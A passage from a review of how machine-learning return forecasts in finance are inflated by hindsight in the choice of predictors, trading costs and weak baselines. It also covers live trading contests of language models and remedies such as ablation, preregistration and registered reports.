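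Setting aside a test period doesn't prevent this. Asset growth, for example, became known as a predictor of low returns through a 2008 paper by Cooper, Gulen and Schill. A model that uses asset growth in a test starting in 1987 benefits from information that investors lacked for two decades. Li and colleagues classify this as look-ahead bias and distinguish it from the luck that McLean and Pontiff measured. Even if every published predictor were genuine, knowing them in 1987 would have been worth a lot of money. The bias in a machine-learning backtest can therefore be much larger than the 10 to 15% shrinkage of a typical predictor.

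Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, measured the effect by using signals whether or not anyone had published them. They applied 76 transformations, such as ratios and changes, to each of 240 accounting items and kept all 18,113 usable signals. They then trained boosted trees and neural networks on these signals, using the same training, validation and test periods as Gu and colleagues but extending the test to 2019. The table compares the annual Sharpe ratios of the long-short portfolios before trading costs.

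| Method and inputs | Equal weights | Larger companies weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, Gu and colleagues | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Boosted trees, 18,113 signals | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Best neural network, Gu and colleagues | 2.45 | 1.35 |
| Neural networks, 18,113 signals | 0.74 to 1.16 | 0.16 to 0.70 |
| Simple ranking rule, 18,113 signals | 1.60 | 1.17 |

The models still made money with the unselected signals, but considerably less. To check that their own code was not the cause, Li and colleagues ran the same methods on the 94 published characteristics. With equal weights, boosted trees had a Sharpe ratio of 2.35 and the neural networks 2.21 to 2.81, at least as good as the earlier results. With the 207 predictors that Chen and Zimmermann collected, boosted trees reached 3.64.

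The two tests differ in more than the hindsight in their inputs. The 18,113 signals come only from annual accounts and were used to forecast returns over a year, while the 94 characteristics include recent returns and trading data and were used to forecast returns every month. Faster information and more frequent trading should raise returns before costs, but rebalancing frequency alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Chen and Zimmermann found that rebalancing annually instead of monthly lowered returns on single predictors by about 25%, whereas the equal-weighted return from boosted trees was 73% lower with the accounting signals (0.95% a month against 3.57%). In the 2023 draft, Li and colleagues removed the previous month's return, a strong short-term predictor, from the 94 characteristics, and the return fell only to 3.04%.

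The simple ranking rule in the last row of the table used the same 18,113 signals as the boosted trees and neural networks, and beat both. For each signal, it builds a long-short portfolio and calculates the t-statistic of the portfolio's past alpha. Every year it buys the tenth of these portfolios with the highest t-statistics and sells short the tenth with the lowest. The rule may have benefited from some hindsight too, since a reviewer suggested it based on a similar analysis that two of the researchers had reported in 2017.

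The 2023 draft attributed the gap to hindsight and described the earlier strategies as impossible to carry out in real time. The published version instead stresses feature engineering, the human work of choosing and transforming a model's inputs. The ranking rule's success supports the published explanation, because the rule found profitable signals using only past data. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues searched accounting data from 1963 to 1980, the strongest signals involved investment, share issuance and other themes that academics published only later. An investor with enough computing power could have found these signals, but the flexible models got much less out of the same accounting data when nobody had narrowed down the inputs first.

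Li and colleagues do not show how much of machine learning's advantage over a simple regression comes from selected inputs. Gu and colleagues' baseline, a three-variable regression, also benefited from hindsight. The published Sharpe ratios are thus better evidence of how well the models could perform with hindsight than of what an investor could have earned.

Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Study on "Machine Learning from a 'Universe' of Signals"*, repeated the original study with only 78 signals and data from 1969 to 2018. Their strategy had a lower Sharpe ratio than the original and no significant alpha. They say this confirms the importance of feature engineering, but they changed both the signals and the period, so the result is weak evidence either way.

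### Forecasting the market from published predictors

Dong, Li, Rapach and Zhou reported in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022 that the past returns of 100 long-short portfolios could forecast the next month's return on the whole US market. Each portfolio was built on one published predictor of individual shares' returns. They combined the portfolios' returns with methods such as the elastic net and averages of many small regressions. According to *Pockets of Predictability (Post #4)*, a 2026 post on Systematically Biased, a blog about replication in finance, several of these methods had an out-of-sample R² of nearly 2% or even 3% relative to the historical mean. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, an R² of that size would roughly triple an investor's average excess return, or increase it even more, which is reason for suspicion.

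Cakici, Fieberg, Metko and Zaremba repeated the study in 2024 with up to 153 predictors in each of 42 other countries. The average R² was negative or close to zero, and investors who followed the forecasts would have done worse than those who simply held the market. They also tried four collections of predictors, including the original one, and the study's original result held only for that one. An unusually high share of the 100 original portfolios forecast the market well, and these were concentrated among predictors based on companies' issuance. *Systematically Biased* had independently found that the average return of a large set of such portfolios had little or no forecasting power.

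This test shows that the choice of predictors matters, since similar machine-learning methods failed with other reasonable sets. It doesn't show that Dong and co-authors chose the 100 portfolios because they worked. A set that researchers assembled for other reasons can happen to fit one country's history, and a journal is more likely to publish a study that used it than one that used another set and found nothing.

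Dong and co-authors have since studied 43 countries outside the US in an unpublished paper. They agree that the predictors have limited power in individual countries, but report strong power when they combine countries into larger groups. Combining countries could reveal a weak signal by averaging out local noise, but it is also a new specification and needs the kind of independent test that the original result did not pass.

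## Trading costs, small stocks and live performance

A machine-learning forecast can be better than a simple baseline without earning investors the profit that a paper reports. Many backtests leave out trading costs and assume that an investor can buy any quantity of shares in tiny companies and sell short whatever stocks the model ranks lowest. Many also average their returns over decades that include a period when markets were much easier to forecast than they are now.

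### Turnover times cost

A portfolio's monthly return after costs is roughly

$$r_{\text{net}}=r_{\text{gross}}-\tau c,$$

where $\tau$ is turnover (the value of all purchases and sales in a month relative to the size of the position) and $c$ is the cost per dollar traded. Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, give the figures for a realistic case. Between 2005 and 2021, their neural network with three hidden layers earned 1.01% a month before costs, with a turnover of 127%. Trading cost 0.26% a month, or about 0.20% per dollar traded, which leaves

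$$1.01\%-1.27\times0.20\%\approx0.76\%.$$

Trading costs reduced the return by a quarter. The portfolio would have broken even at a trading cost of $1.01/1.27$, or about 0.80%, per dollar traded. Shares of very small companies can cost that much to trade, but the actual cost was far lower because the portfolio gave more weight to large companies.

The 0.20% covers only the gap between buying and selling prices. It leaves out the price movement that a large order causes and the fee for borrowing shares to sell short. If the shares on the short side cost 12% a year to borrow, the fee would be 1% a month, about as much as the return before costs. Some shares cannot be borrowed at any price.

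Costs add up quickly when a model trades every day. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a comparison of quantum and conventional models for ranking shares, the models replaced between 34% and 72% of each side of the portfolio daily. At that rate, a round-trip cost of only 0.05% comes to between 0.7% and 1.5% a month, and the Sharpe ratios after this cost ranged from −0.89 to −2.94. Ten of the eleven models lost money even before costs, so costs were not the main problem. Averaging each model's break-even cost over only the tests in which it made money would have hidden these losses, because every model would have seemed able to cover a small cost.

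Some papers that subtract trading costs still leave out some of the costs and limits of short selling. *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* (2026) tests a network that takes price charts as input and rebalances every five trading days. Trading costs cut its profits materially, especially for the long-short portfolio, which pays to trade on both sides. The calculation excludes borrowing fees and the difficulty of finding shares to borrow, and according to the paper, its long-short figures do not describe a strategy an investor could fully carry out.

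### Small companies

In 2023 Cakici, Fieberg, Metko and Zaremba published a test of when and where machine learning forecasts share returns well. They used eight models, from linear regression to neural networks, and data on 153 characteristics of US companies between 1972 and 2020. They trained each model on seven years of data, validated it on the next three and used it to forecast returns for the following year. Their portfolios bought the fifth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the fifth with the lowest, giving larger companies more weight.

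The table shows the range of annual alphas before costs across the eight models, as reported by Alpha Architect and CXO Advisory's *Robustness of Machine Learning Return Forecasting*.

| Companies and period | Forecast horizon | Annual alpha, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies | One month | 18.9% to 31.1% |
| All companies | One month | 10.2% to 19.2% |
| Large companies | One month | 3.5% to 9.1% |
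| All companies | One year | 4.1% to 9.8% |
| Large companies, 2001–2020 | One year | −3.7% to −0.4% |

A researcher could truthfully report a return of either 31% or −3.7% from the same research design. The monthly models relied heavily on how often a share went a whole day without trading and on short-term reversal, the tendency of shares that fell last month to recover. Both signals matter most for illiquid companies, whose shares cost the most to trade. The last row puts machine learning at a disadvantage in one respect, because yearly forecasts make little use of fast-moving information. Monthly forecasts for all companies still earned roughly 7% to 12% a year over the latest 20 years, before costs.

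Rahimikia and colleagues also found the highest Sharpe ratios among smaller stocks when they tested pretrained models. They advise readers to treat the portfolios as a way to compare forecasts, not as strategies to trade.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, measured how much profit remains when investors avoid shares that are hard to trade. They trained deep-learning models on data from 1957 onwards and tested them on US shares from 1987 to 2017. The long-short portfolios earned between 0.95% and 2.18% a month before restrictions, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Promise of Machine Learning* (2023). Profits fell considerably when the researchers excluded the smallest companies, companies in financial distress or periods of high market volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduced profits further.

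However, simpler methods lost a similar proportion of their returns under the same restrictions. If a network earns 2% a month and a regression earns 1%, and the restrictions halve both, the network still earns twice as much but its lead falls from 1 percentage point to 0.5. Avramov and colleagues also found that the stocks the models bought made money without the short positions, that profits continued in recent years and that the risk of large losses was low. finews.asia reports a return of 3.56% a month during crises such as the crash of 1987, with the smallest companies excluded.

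### Easier decades

A long test period can give too much weight to market conditions that no longer exist. Harbourfront Quant's *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for S&P 500 Return Prediction* summarises a 2026 study by Olson, Nusair and Galariotis, who forecast the next day's return on the S&P 500 from 1970 to 2024. They trained 12 models and three combinations of models on rolling ten-year windows, using prices, trading volume, volatility and simple measures of investor mood. Their strategy held shares when the forecast was positive and government bills otherwise.

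Before costs, the profits were around 20% a year or more from 1970 to 1987 and about 5% to 9% a year from 1988 to 2024. Trading costs often consumed all of the later profit. If the later profits averaged 7% a year, the average over all 55 years would be about 11%, well above what an investor could have earned in the last 37.

Investors may not have been able to earn even the early profits. Futures on the S&P 500 began trading only in 1982, so before then an investor had to buy or sell hundreds of different stocks to follow a daily signal. The index's closing value also included out-of-date prices for stocks that had not traded recently, which makes an index look more predictable than it is.

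Olson and colleagues conclude that machine learning can produce profits if researchers keep retraining the models, but that these profits shrink as markets adapt. The three best methods were the elastic net, logistic regression and boosted trees. The first two are linear, so the study provides little evidence that daily index forecasts need a complicated model.

### Returns that survive

Azevedo and colleagues combined these corrections in one study of individual US shares. They started with up to 320 predictors and a test period from 2000, as a typical paper might. They then limited the models to predictors that had already been published, because returns on predictors tend to decline after publication. They also moved the start of the test to 2005 and subtracted trading costs. The table shows average monthly returns on long-short portfolios that give larger companies more weight.

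| Model | Typical backtest | Published predictors only | From 2005 | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.30% | 0.80% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Elastic net | 1.48% | 1.15% | 0.83% | 0.64% |
| Neural network, three layers | 1.82% | 1.23% | 1.01% | 0.76% |
| LSTM, one layer | 1.80% | 1.94% | 1.60% | 1.39% |
| Average of nine models | 1.80% | 1.34% | 1.00% | 0.77% |

The average return fell by 57%. Restricting the predictors removed 0.46 percentage points, the later start 0.34 and trading costs 0.23. For portfolios dominated by large companies in recent years, hindsight in the choice of predictors is therefore a bigger concern than trading costs.

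A substantial gain remains, however. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov found that 204 portfolios, each built on a single predictor, earned an average of 0.68% a month before costs, 0.44% after costs, and 0.09% after both costs and the decline in returns following publication. The average machine-learning model in the table earned about eight times that 0.09%.

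The comparison between complex and simple models is closer. After costs, the three-layer network had a Sharpe ratio of 0.59, the same as the elastic net, and the four-layer network had 0.49. Only the two LSTMs, at 0.84 and 0.81, were clearly ahead, and much of their lead came from 2009, when the other strategies lost heavily and the LSTMs did not. Over 17 years a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.24, so a gap of 0.25 that depends largely on one episode is weak evidence that LSTMs are better. Azevedo and colleagues also singled out the LSTMs after seeing the results of all nine models.

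Esakia and Goltz (2025) asked whether such gains come from using more information or from nonlinear models. According to Systematically Biased's *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, they tested both ridge regression and a three-layer neural network with six well-known predictors, such as size and momentum, and with 94. Their data cover US shares from 1963 to 2021.

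They ran all four versions under three sets of conditions. The standard setting includes the smallest companies and predictors not yet known at the time, and ignores trading costs. The intermediate setting excludes those companies and predictors, and the realistic setting also accounts for trading costs when building the portfolio. The network with 94 predictors earned 3.63% a month in the standard setting, 1.45% in the intermediate one and 0.79% in the realistic one.

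Most of the gain from nonlinearity disappeared as test conditions became more realistic. Swedroe (2026) reports in *Machine Learning in Investing* that nonlinearity added about 1% a month in the standard setting. In the intermediate setting, it added about 0.40% a month with 94 predictors, which was only marginally significant, and no significant amount with six. Under realistic conditions, the six-predictor regression lost 0.07% a month and the six-predictor network earned 0.14%, a difference that chance could explain. The wider set of predictors still added about 0.70% a month.

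Some of the lost profit came from predictors whose gains depended on the smallest companies or mostly disappeared after trading costs. Company size contributed 0.48 percentage points a month in the standard setting but reduced returns once Esakia and Goltz excluded the smallest companies. Short-term reversal's contribution fell from 0.41 points to 0.03 after costs.

After costs, the network with 94 predictors still beat the six-predictor regression by 0.86 percentage points a month, a gap too large to attribute to luck. This is a real advantage over a simple baseline, but a linear model with the same 94 predictors would capture most of it, and the advantage shrinks to 0.27 points a month for investors who can't sell short.

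Esakia and Goltz also showed that a model can reduce its trading costs by replacing a share only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the trade. This rule cut costs by 66% to 72% while reducing turnover by only 25% to 40%, because it mainly avoided the expensive trades. Azevedo and colleagues had less success with cruder methods. Of the ten they tried, only holding positions for two months instead of one raised the average return after costs, by 0.07 percentage points a month.

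Several other papers report networks that still perform well after substantial trading costs. In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025), some versions of a neural model kept a Sharpe ratio above 1 at a cost of 0.75% on monthly turnover. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) reports that networks with shortcut connections between layers kept their lead over plain networks at costs of 0.10% and 0.50% per dollar traded, although their turnover was more than two dollars a month per dollar of capital. That comparison does not show whether either kind of network beats a simple baseline.

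The largest claim comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), in which 20 shares picked daily by an AI system earn an alpha of about 0.18% a day. The paper puts direct trading costs at about a tenth of that or less. Roughly 60% of the shares change each day, so daily purchases and sales total about 1.2 times the portfolio's value. Costs stay within a tenth of the alpha only if they are at most 0.015% of the value traded, which is possible for the most heavily traded companies. At 0.05%, they would take a third of the alpha. But the alpha adds up to about 45% a year before costs, so investors should see a much longer record before believing the result.

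Blitz, Hoogteijling and colleagues (2023) reviewed this literature from an asset manager's viewpoint and concluded that practical limits reduce machine learning's advantage but probably don't eliminate it. They work for Robeco, an asset manager with a commercial interest in such methods, but the net returns measured by Azevedo and colleagues and by Esakia and Goltz support a similar view for shares.

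### Corporate bonds

Profits disappear more completely in corporate bonds, which may go weeks without a trade. An investor who wants $2 million of a bond can place one large order and wait, perhaps more than a month, or split it into small orders and pay dealers a wider spread on each.

In the backtests in *The Low Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Dickerson, Nozawa and Robotti (2024) counted an order as failed if the bond had no trade of the required size that month, and assumed the uninvested money earned only the risk-free rate. For each strategy, they then chose the trade size that gave the highest return after costs, usually between $2 million and $10 million.

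One bond study trained penalised regressions, regression trees and neural networks on 200 characteristics of bonds and their issuers. A strategy based on the average of the models' forecasts earned an alpha of 0.48% a month before costs and 0.07% after. Spreads reduced the alpha by 0.22 percentage points and trading delays by 0.19, so a backtest that included spreads but assumed immediate trades would have missed nearly half of the cost. Every strategy's alpha was close to zero after costs.

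Dickerson and colleagues also calculated how much monthly alpha a bond strategy must earn before costs to keep 0.20% after them. It needs 0.36% at a monthly turnover of 10% and 0.61% at 30%. The same amount of trading costs several times more in bonds than in shares, so a method that works for shares can fail for bonds even if it forecasts equally well.

They also looked at the returns of actual corporate bond funds, in case their tests had missed better strategies. Only 8.5% of the funds had a significant alpha after costs, and those alphas averaged 0.18% a month. Few of these funds may have used machine learning, but their results suggest that professional investors had not found large profits with other strategies.

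### The M6 competition

All of these returns are simulated, and the researchers could see the test period when they designed their studies. The M6 forecasting competition, organised by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, avoided this problem by requiring forecasts of future returns. It ran for twelve four-week rounds from March 2022 to February 2023 and covered 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds.

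For each asset, contestants gave the probability that its return over the next four weeks would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth and so on. The organisers scored them with the ranked probability score,

$$\text{RPS}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k-O_k)^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in one of the lowest $k$ groups, and $O_k$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The benchmark gave every group a probability of 20%. Because a fifth of the assets must finish in each group, it scores exactly 0.16 every time.

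Only about a quarter of the 163 ranked teams forecast better than this benchmark, which needs no data. The best teams improved on it by only a few per cent. Teams also chose portfolios, and a little over a quarter of them earned a better return for their risk than a portfolio of all 100 assets in equal amounts. A team's forecasts had little connection to its investment results.

The forecasting result is more informative than the portfolio result because each team made 1,200 forecasts but had only one year of portfolio returns. The teams used many methods, so the forecasting result is not a test of machine learning alone. It shows how often forecasters with data and models do worse than a rule with no fitted parameters when they cannot revise their methods after seeing the outcome.

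### Funds run by machine learning

Investment funds provide a longer but patchy live record. Buczynski and colleagues compared the articles they reviewed with real funds, counting only funds that relied mainly on machine learning to make decisions. This excluded firms such as Man AHL that use it as one tool among many. The funds that qualified were few and managed very little money by industry standards. Buczynski and colleagues found notable failures among them and a conspicuous lack of well-known successes.

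This is evidence against the strongest academic claims, because a method that predicted the direction of the market 80% of the time would soon have attracted a lot of money. It is weaker evidence against modest gains, because funds protect their methods and outsiders often can't tell which funds rely on machine learning. A firm with a profitable model may also trade only its own money. Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, makes this point about trading by language models in an article from ThinkAdvisor (2026). He tracks no AI trading bot with a lasting advantage, but expects that when one starts working, "you will not hear about it for a while."

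### Live trading by language models

Since late 2025 several groups have given language models money to trade and published the results. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the AI company Nof1. In its first season, which ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a cryptocurrency and allow heavy borrowing. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contests, gives the returns.

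| Model | Return over 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

The contest had no baseline, such as holding bitcoin over the same 17 days. Nof1 now plans to add buy-and-hold and simple momentum strategies for comparison.

From 20 November 2025, Nof1 ran four more contests of about two weeks, in which eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 did best, returning 34.6% in the contest that let models see their rivals' standing and 12.1% across all four. Qwen, the earlier winner, made 1,418 trades in that contest, while Grok made 158. By late November 2026, Nof1 had not yet started its second season.

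In 2026, language models traded currencies live for six weeks in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Qwen gained nearly 10%, Kimi and Seed also made money, and GLM and GPT roughly broke even. Claude and MiniMax lost money, and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each made more than 1,000 trades.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) describes two much larger groups of agents. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. In the second, roughly 100 agents at a time traded perpetual futures from June to August. The second group was unprofitable and did worse than ordinary retail traders on the same exchange. Of its positions, 43.2% were at least 3% in profit at some point in their first 24 hours, but about half of those closed at a loss.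 A mechanical rule for closing positions would have added 0.39% per position, though this overstates the benefit if T.J. chose the rule's settings after seeing these trades.

When T.J. replayed 416 of the recorded situations to a set of leading models, the quality of their decisions did not differ significantly. The wide gaps in the public rankings may therefore be a poor guide to which model trades best. Language models have done no better at forecasting without trading. All four in the live ForecastGym records were less accurate than the market price.

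### What a short record can show

The table applies the $1/\sqrt{y}$ formula for luck in an annual Sharpe ratio to these live records. The figures are rough because the formula assumes steady risk, which heavily leveraged positions don't have.

| Live record | Length | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 4.6 |
| HKU Business School | 6 weeks | 2.9 |
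| T.J.'s later group | about 3 months | 2.0 |
| M6 competition | about 1 year | 1.0 |

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, similar to the US market's, needs 16 years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. These records are therefore too short to show whether a model has modest skill or none. A ranking is even less informative, because at least one contestant will usually make money. If eight models had no skill and each had an independent 50% chance of a profit, at least one would make money more than 99% of the time. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found a profitable model in every one, but the median model made money in only two.

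A short live record can refute an extravagant claim much more easily than a modest one. Rahimikia and colleagues backtested a CatBoost portfolio that had a Sharpe ratio of 6.39 before costs. If an investor could really achieve that ratio, the expected result would be two standard errors above zero after about five weeks of live trading, and six months without a profit would almost rule out a ratio that high.

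Live trading also gives reliable information about behaviour, because the number of trades and the fees paid are recorded directly. A model that trades 1,418 times in two weeks incurs fees on every trade, whether or not it has any skill. Outcomes cannot leak to the model, because they have not happened yet when it trades. But a live test cannot be repeated on the same days, and *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) notes that language models can trade very differently from run to run even with identical settings.

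Repeated backtests can measure this variation. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models 91 times on US shares in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. In the median run, the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, almost exactly what the formula gives for one year.

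No run had a significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to styles such as growth and momentum accounted for 78% of the median run's return, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than any agent. The models' training data probably included information about 2020 and 2022, which should have helped them. Wang did not test the strongest models available.

Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Quant-Arena*, tested frontier models on a task closer to a researcher's job. Nine models wrote code to select Chinese shares, received feedback only on 2022 and 2023, and then had to commit to one strategy for 2024. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score. After costs, none of the nine beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts, though one year is too short to show that they can't beat it.

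## Preregistration, strong baselines and other remedies

The Quant-Arena result is informative only because the paper included a simple baseline. Adding a baseline that could plausibly win is the easiest remedy. It removes gains that come from a weak comparison, and most such baselines take minutes to run.

### Strong baselines

The right baseline depends on the target. A reasonable minimum is:

| Target | Minimum baselines |
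|---|---|
| Price or index level | Persistence forecast |
| Return on a whole market | Historical mean; for a trading rule, also holding the market and a simple momentum rule |
| Returns on individual shares | Forecast of zero; regression on size, book-to-market and momentum; linear model with all of the new model's predictors; for a portfolio, every share in equal amounts |
| Volatility | HAR model |
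| Interest-rate and funding spreads | Persistence forecast; linear regression on the spread's own past values |
| Option prices | Black–Scholes formula with the previous day's implied volatility |
| Option hedges | Black–Scholes delta with implied volatility, corrected for the leverage effect |
| Default and fraud | Past rate; logistic regression |
| Events with a prediction market | Market price |

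The baselines need as much tuning as the model. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) that researchers may put more effort into tuning the method they propose than the methods they compare it with. Authors can address this concern by reporting how many configurations they tried for each method.

Researchers should also compare a trading strategy with a simpler rule that makes similar trades. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested whether AI models that read company news could predict the share prices of S&P 500 companies. One strategy bought shares priced far below the value that a model inferred from the news, and sold short those priced far above it. They compared it with a rule that ignored the news, bought the day's losers and sold its winners. The two portfolios shared 92% of their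 positions, and their daily returns had a correlation of 0.96, so reading the news contributed very little. The researchers also built 100 portfolios from random signals about the same events. Even before trading costs, none of their strategies beat 95 of the 100.

Authors can get around this remedy by choosing the baselines after seeing the results and dropping any that won. Leaked future information can also make a baseline too strong. In the study by Dehkordi and colleagues, two baselines that used a data vendor's labels for each news item had the highest test scores. The vendor had produced the labels after the price reaction was known, so the researchers did not treat these scores as a fair benchmark.

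### Ablation

In an ablation, researchers remove the component they credit for a result and keep everything else the same. This tests whether the gain came from that component or from something else, such as better data preparation.

*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* is an ablation of its authors' earlier model, a network containing a small simulated quantum circuit. They had reported a Sharpe ratio 72% above that of their best conventional baseline, over only 22 days. The network condenses 20 days of data on a share into eight numbers, passes these through a circuit with 18 adjustable parameters, and ranks the shares using both the eight numbers and the circuit's output. To find out what the circuit added, the researchers replaced it with various alternatives and ran the same training code on 2,000 Tokyo shares. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios before costs over 500 test days.

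| In the circuit's place | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.006 |
| Trained circuit | −0.088 |
| Circuit frozen at its random starting parameters | −0.096 |
| Ordinary function with as many parameters | −0.224 |

None of these ratios differs significantly from zero, since the standard error over 500 days is about 0.7. The gap between two versions can be estimated much more precisely when their portfolios hold nearly the same shares, because chance then affects both in nearly the same way. The trained circuit beat the frozen one by 0.008, with a standard error of 0.0075. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is reliably smaller than a stated margin, showed that the gap was smaller than 0.03, so training the circuit added almost nothing. In the comparison with no circuit, the test could show only that the difference was below 0.50, which is as large as the US market's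 Sharpe ratio.

The researchers disclose that they chose the margin of 0.03 after seeing the standard error. They also had to make sure the ordinary function was a fair replacement. With the usual small starting parameters, its output would have shrunk about a thousandfold, which would have put it at a disadvantage against the circuit.

### Preregistering a forecasting model

A preregistration is a dated public record of the model, data, baseline and measure, made before the results are known. It targets reporting bias by letting readers compare the finished paper with the plan. Researchers in medicine and experimental psychology adopted it for testing hypotheses. Forecasters need a different form of it, because they can't specify a model before they have trained any.

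Hofman and colleagues therefore split the record in two. Before training, researchers write down the question, the outcome and how to measure it, the inputs, the training and test data, any filtering, the measures of success and the baselines. After choosing a model but before testing it, they write down the method, its settings and random seeds, whether anyone has already seen the test data, and any departures from the first part.

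An example from social media shows why the first part matters. Hofman and co-authors had earlier tried to predict how widely a post would spread. When they predicted whether a post would receive at least ten re-posts, their accuracy was close to 100%, because very few posts receive that many. When they used the same data and model to predict the number of re-posts, the R² was about 35%. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and discard the second without touching the test data.

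Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one way of defining the outcome or preparing the data. When asked what they would do if the test accuracy was disappointing, three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as shrinking the network or changing the inputs, even though the form was designed to prevent this. The study shows that the problem is common, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the form improves published results.

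Dehkordi and colleagues tried the idea more fully in finance. They wrote their plan on 24 October 2026, before producing any model output. They trained one model on news from July 2024 to June 2025 and validated it on the last two quarters of 2025. They then recorded a hash of the plan and code files, a short string that changes if anyone edits them. A software lock blocked access to the January to July 2026 outcomes until the hash was recorded.

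Their measure was the information coefficient, the rank correlation between forecasts and actual price moves across companies on the same day, averaged over days.

| Model | October–December 2025 (validation) | January–July 2026 (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin, which the researchers trained on financial news | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| d1-ultra (commercial) | 0.097 | 0.039 |
| span-02 (commercial) | 0.099 | 0.041 |
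| drex-v2.0 (commercial) | 0.075 | 0.044 |

Laya-Fin had also scored 0.055 in the previous quarter, so without the sealed test the researchers could have reported a signal that held up twice. Its test score was only 1.7 standard errors above zero. They had picked it as their main model for its validation score, so luck probably explains part of the drop. But they had chosen the commercial models on earlier data, and those scores also fell by about half, so conditions had probably changed too. None of the study's five main hypotheses held up.

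After opening the test data, the researchers also searched 75 combinations of model and market condition for a signal that investors could trade on after the market opened. Eight passed a strict rule in both validation quarters, with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 before costs. On the test data, five of the eight changed sign, and all eight lost money after costs.

Researchers can get around preregistration by writing a vague plan, or by departing from the plan and relying on nobody checking. They can also register ten plans and publish one, because the usual registration websites let authors keep a plan private until they choose to release it. Preregistration also doesn't fix a poor baseline or an unrealistic test that is part of the plan.

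### Registered reports in accounting and finance

Registered reports also address publication bias. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe how they split peer review into two stages. Reviewers first judge the question, methods and analysis plan. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly.

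The Journal of Accounting Research tried this for its 2017 conference. It asked for projects that would gather at least some new data, so that authors could credibly say they did not know the outcome. Authors submitted 71 proposals, and editors accepted eight after at least two rounds of revision (Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven, 2018, *No System Is Perfect*).

The eight papers reported weaker results than published research usually does. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, several could have looked stronger if the authors had been free to choose which hypotheses, subsamples and analyses to emphasise. Similarly, registered reports in psychology had positive results less than half as often as ordinary papers. Finance seems to have no comparable figure, and eight papers are too few to estimate one. The eight also had larger samples and more ambitious data collection than typical papers.

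Under this format, authors with a guaranteed publication had little reason to keep improving a paper once they had the results, and Bloomfield and colleagues judged that most of the eight could have been more thorough. They also surveyed accounting researchers who had recently published in the traditional way. The nearly 300 respondents generally thought that the freedom to adjust a study after seeing the data improved research. They worried most about authors choosing which measures and analyses to report. In *No System is Perfect*, a post about the paper, Gelman (2018) reproduces one professor's story about an experiment the professor ran as a doctoral student. The effect appeared in only one half of the design, and the dissertation committee advised leaving out the half that "didn't work".

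The journal has continued the format on a small scale. In its *Request for Registered Reports* (2023), it announced a third conference for October 2024 and said it would take proposals every three years. The Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance also gives good protocols provisional acceptance before data collection begins, according to its *Registered Reports guidelines for reviewers and authors*.

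### Data that everyone has already seen

The request for new data reflects the main difficulty with preregistering a backtest. A psychologist who registers an experiment can't know how the participants will behave, but a finance researcher who registers a test on US shares from 1990 to 2020 already knows that markets crashed in 2008, that momentum strategies lost heavily in 2009 and that large technology companies then did very well. The researcher has also read papers that used the same data. A plan written with this knowledge can favour a method without any deliberate cheating.

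The strictest remedy is to record forecasts before the events they predict, as the organisers of the M6 competition required. Dehkordi and colleagues have registered a test of this kind on news published from 22 October 2026, after the release of all the models they used. They registered it on 29 October, when the first week of news was already public, but this matters little in a long test.

If the true information coefficient is 0.020, as Laya-Fin scored, this kind of test would need about 390 trading days, or more than a year and a half, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is still much faster than waiting for a significant Sharpe ratio, because each day provides forecasts for many companies.

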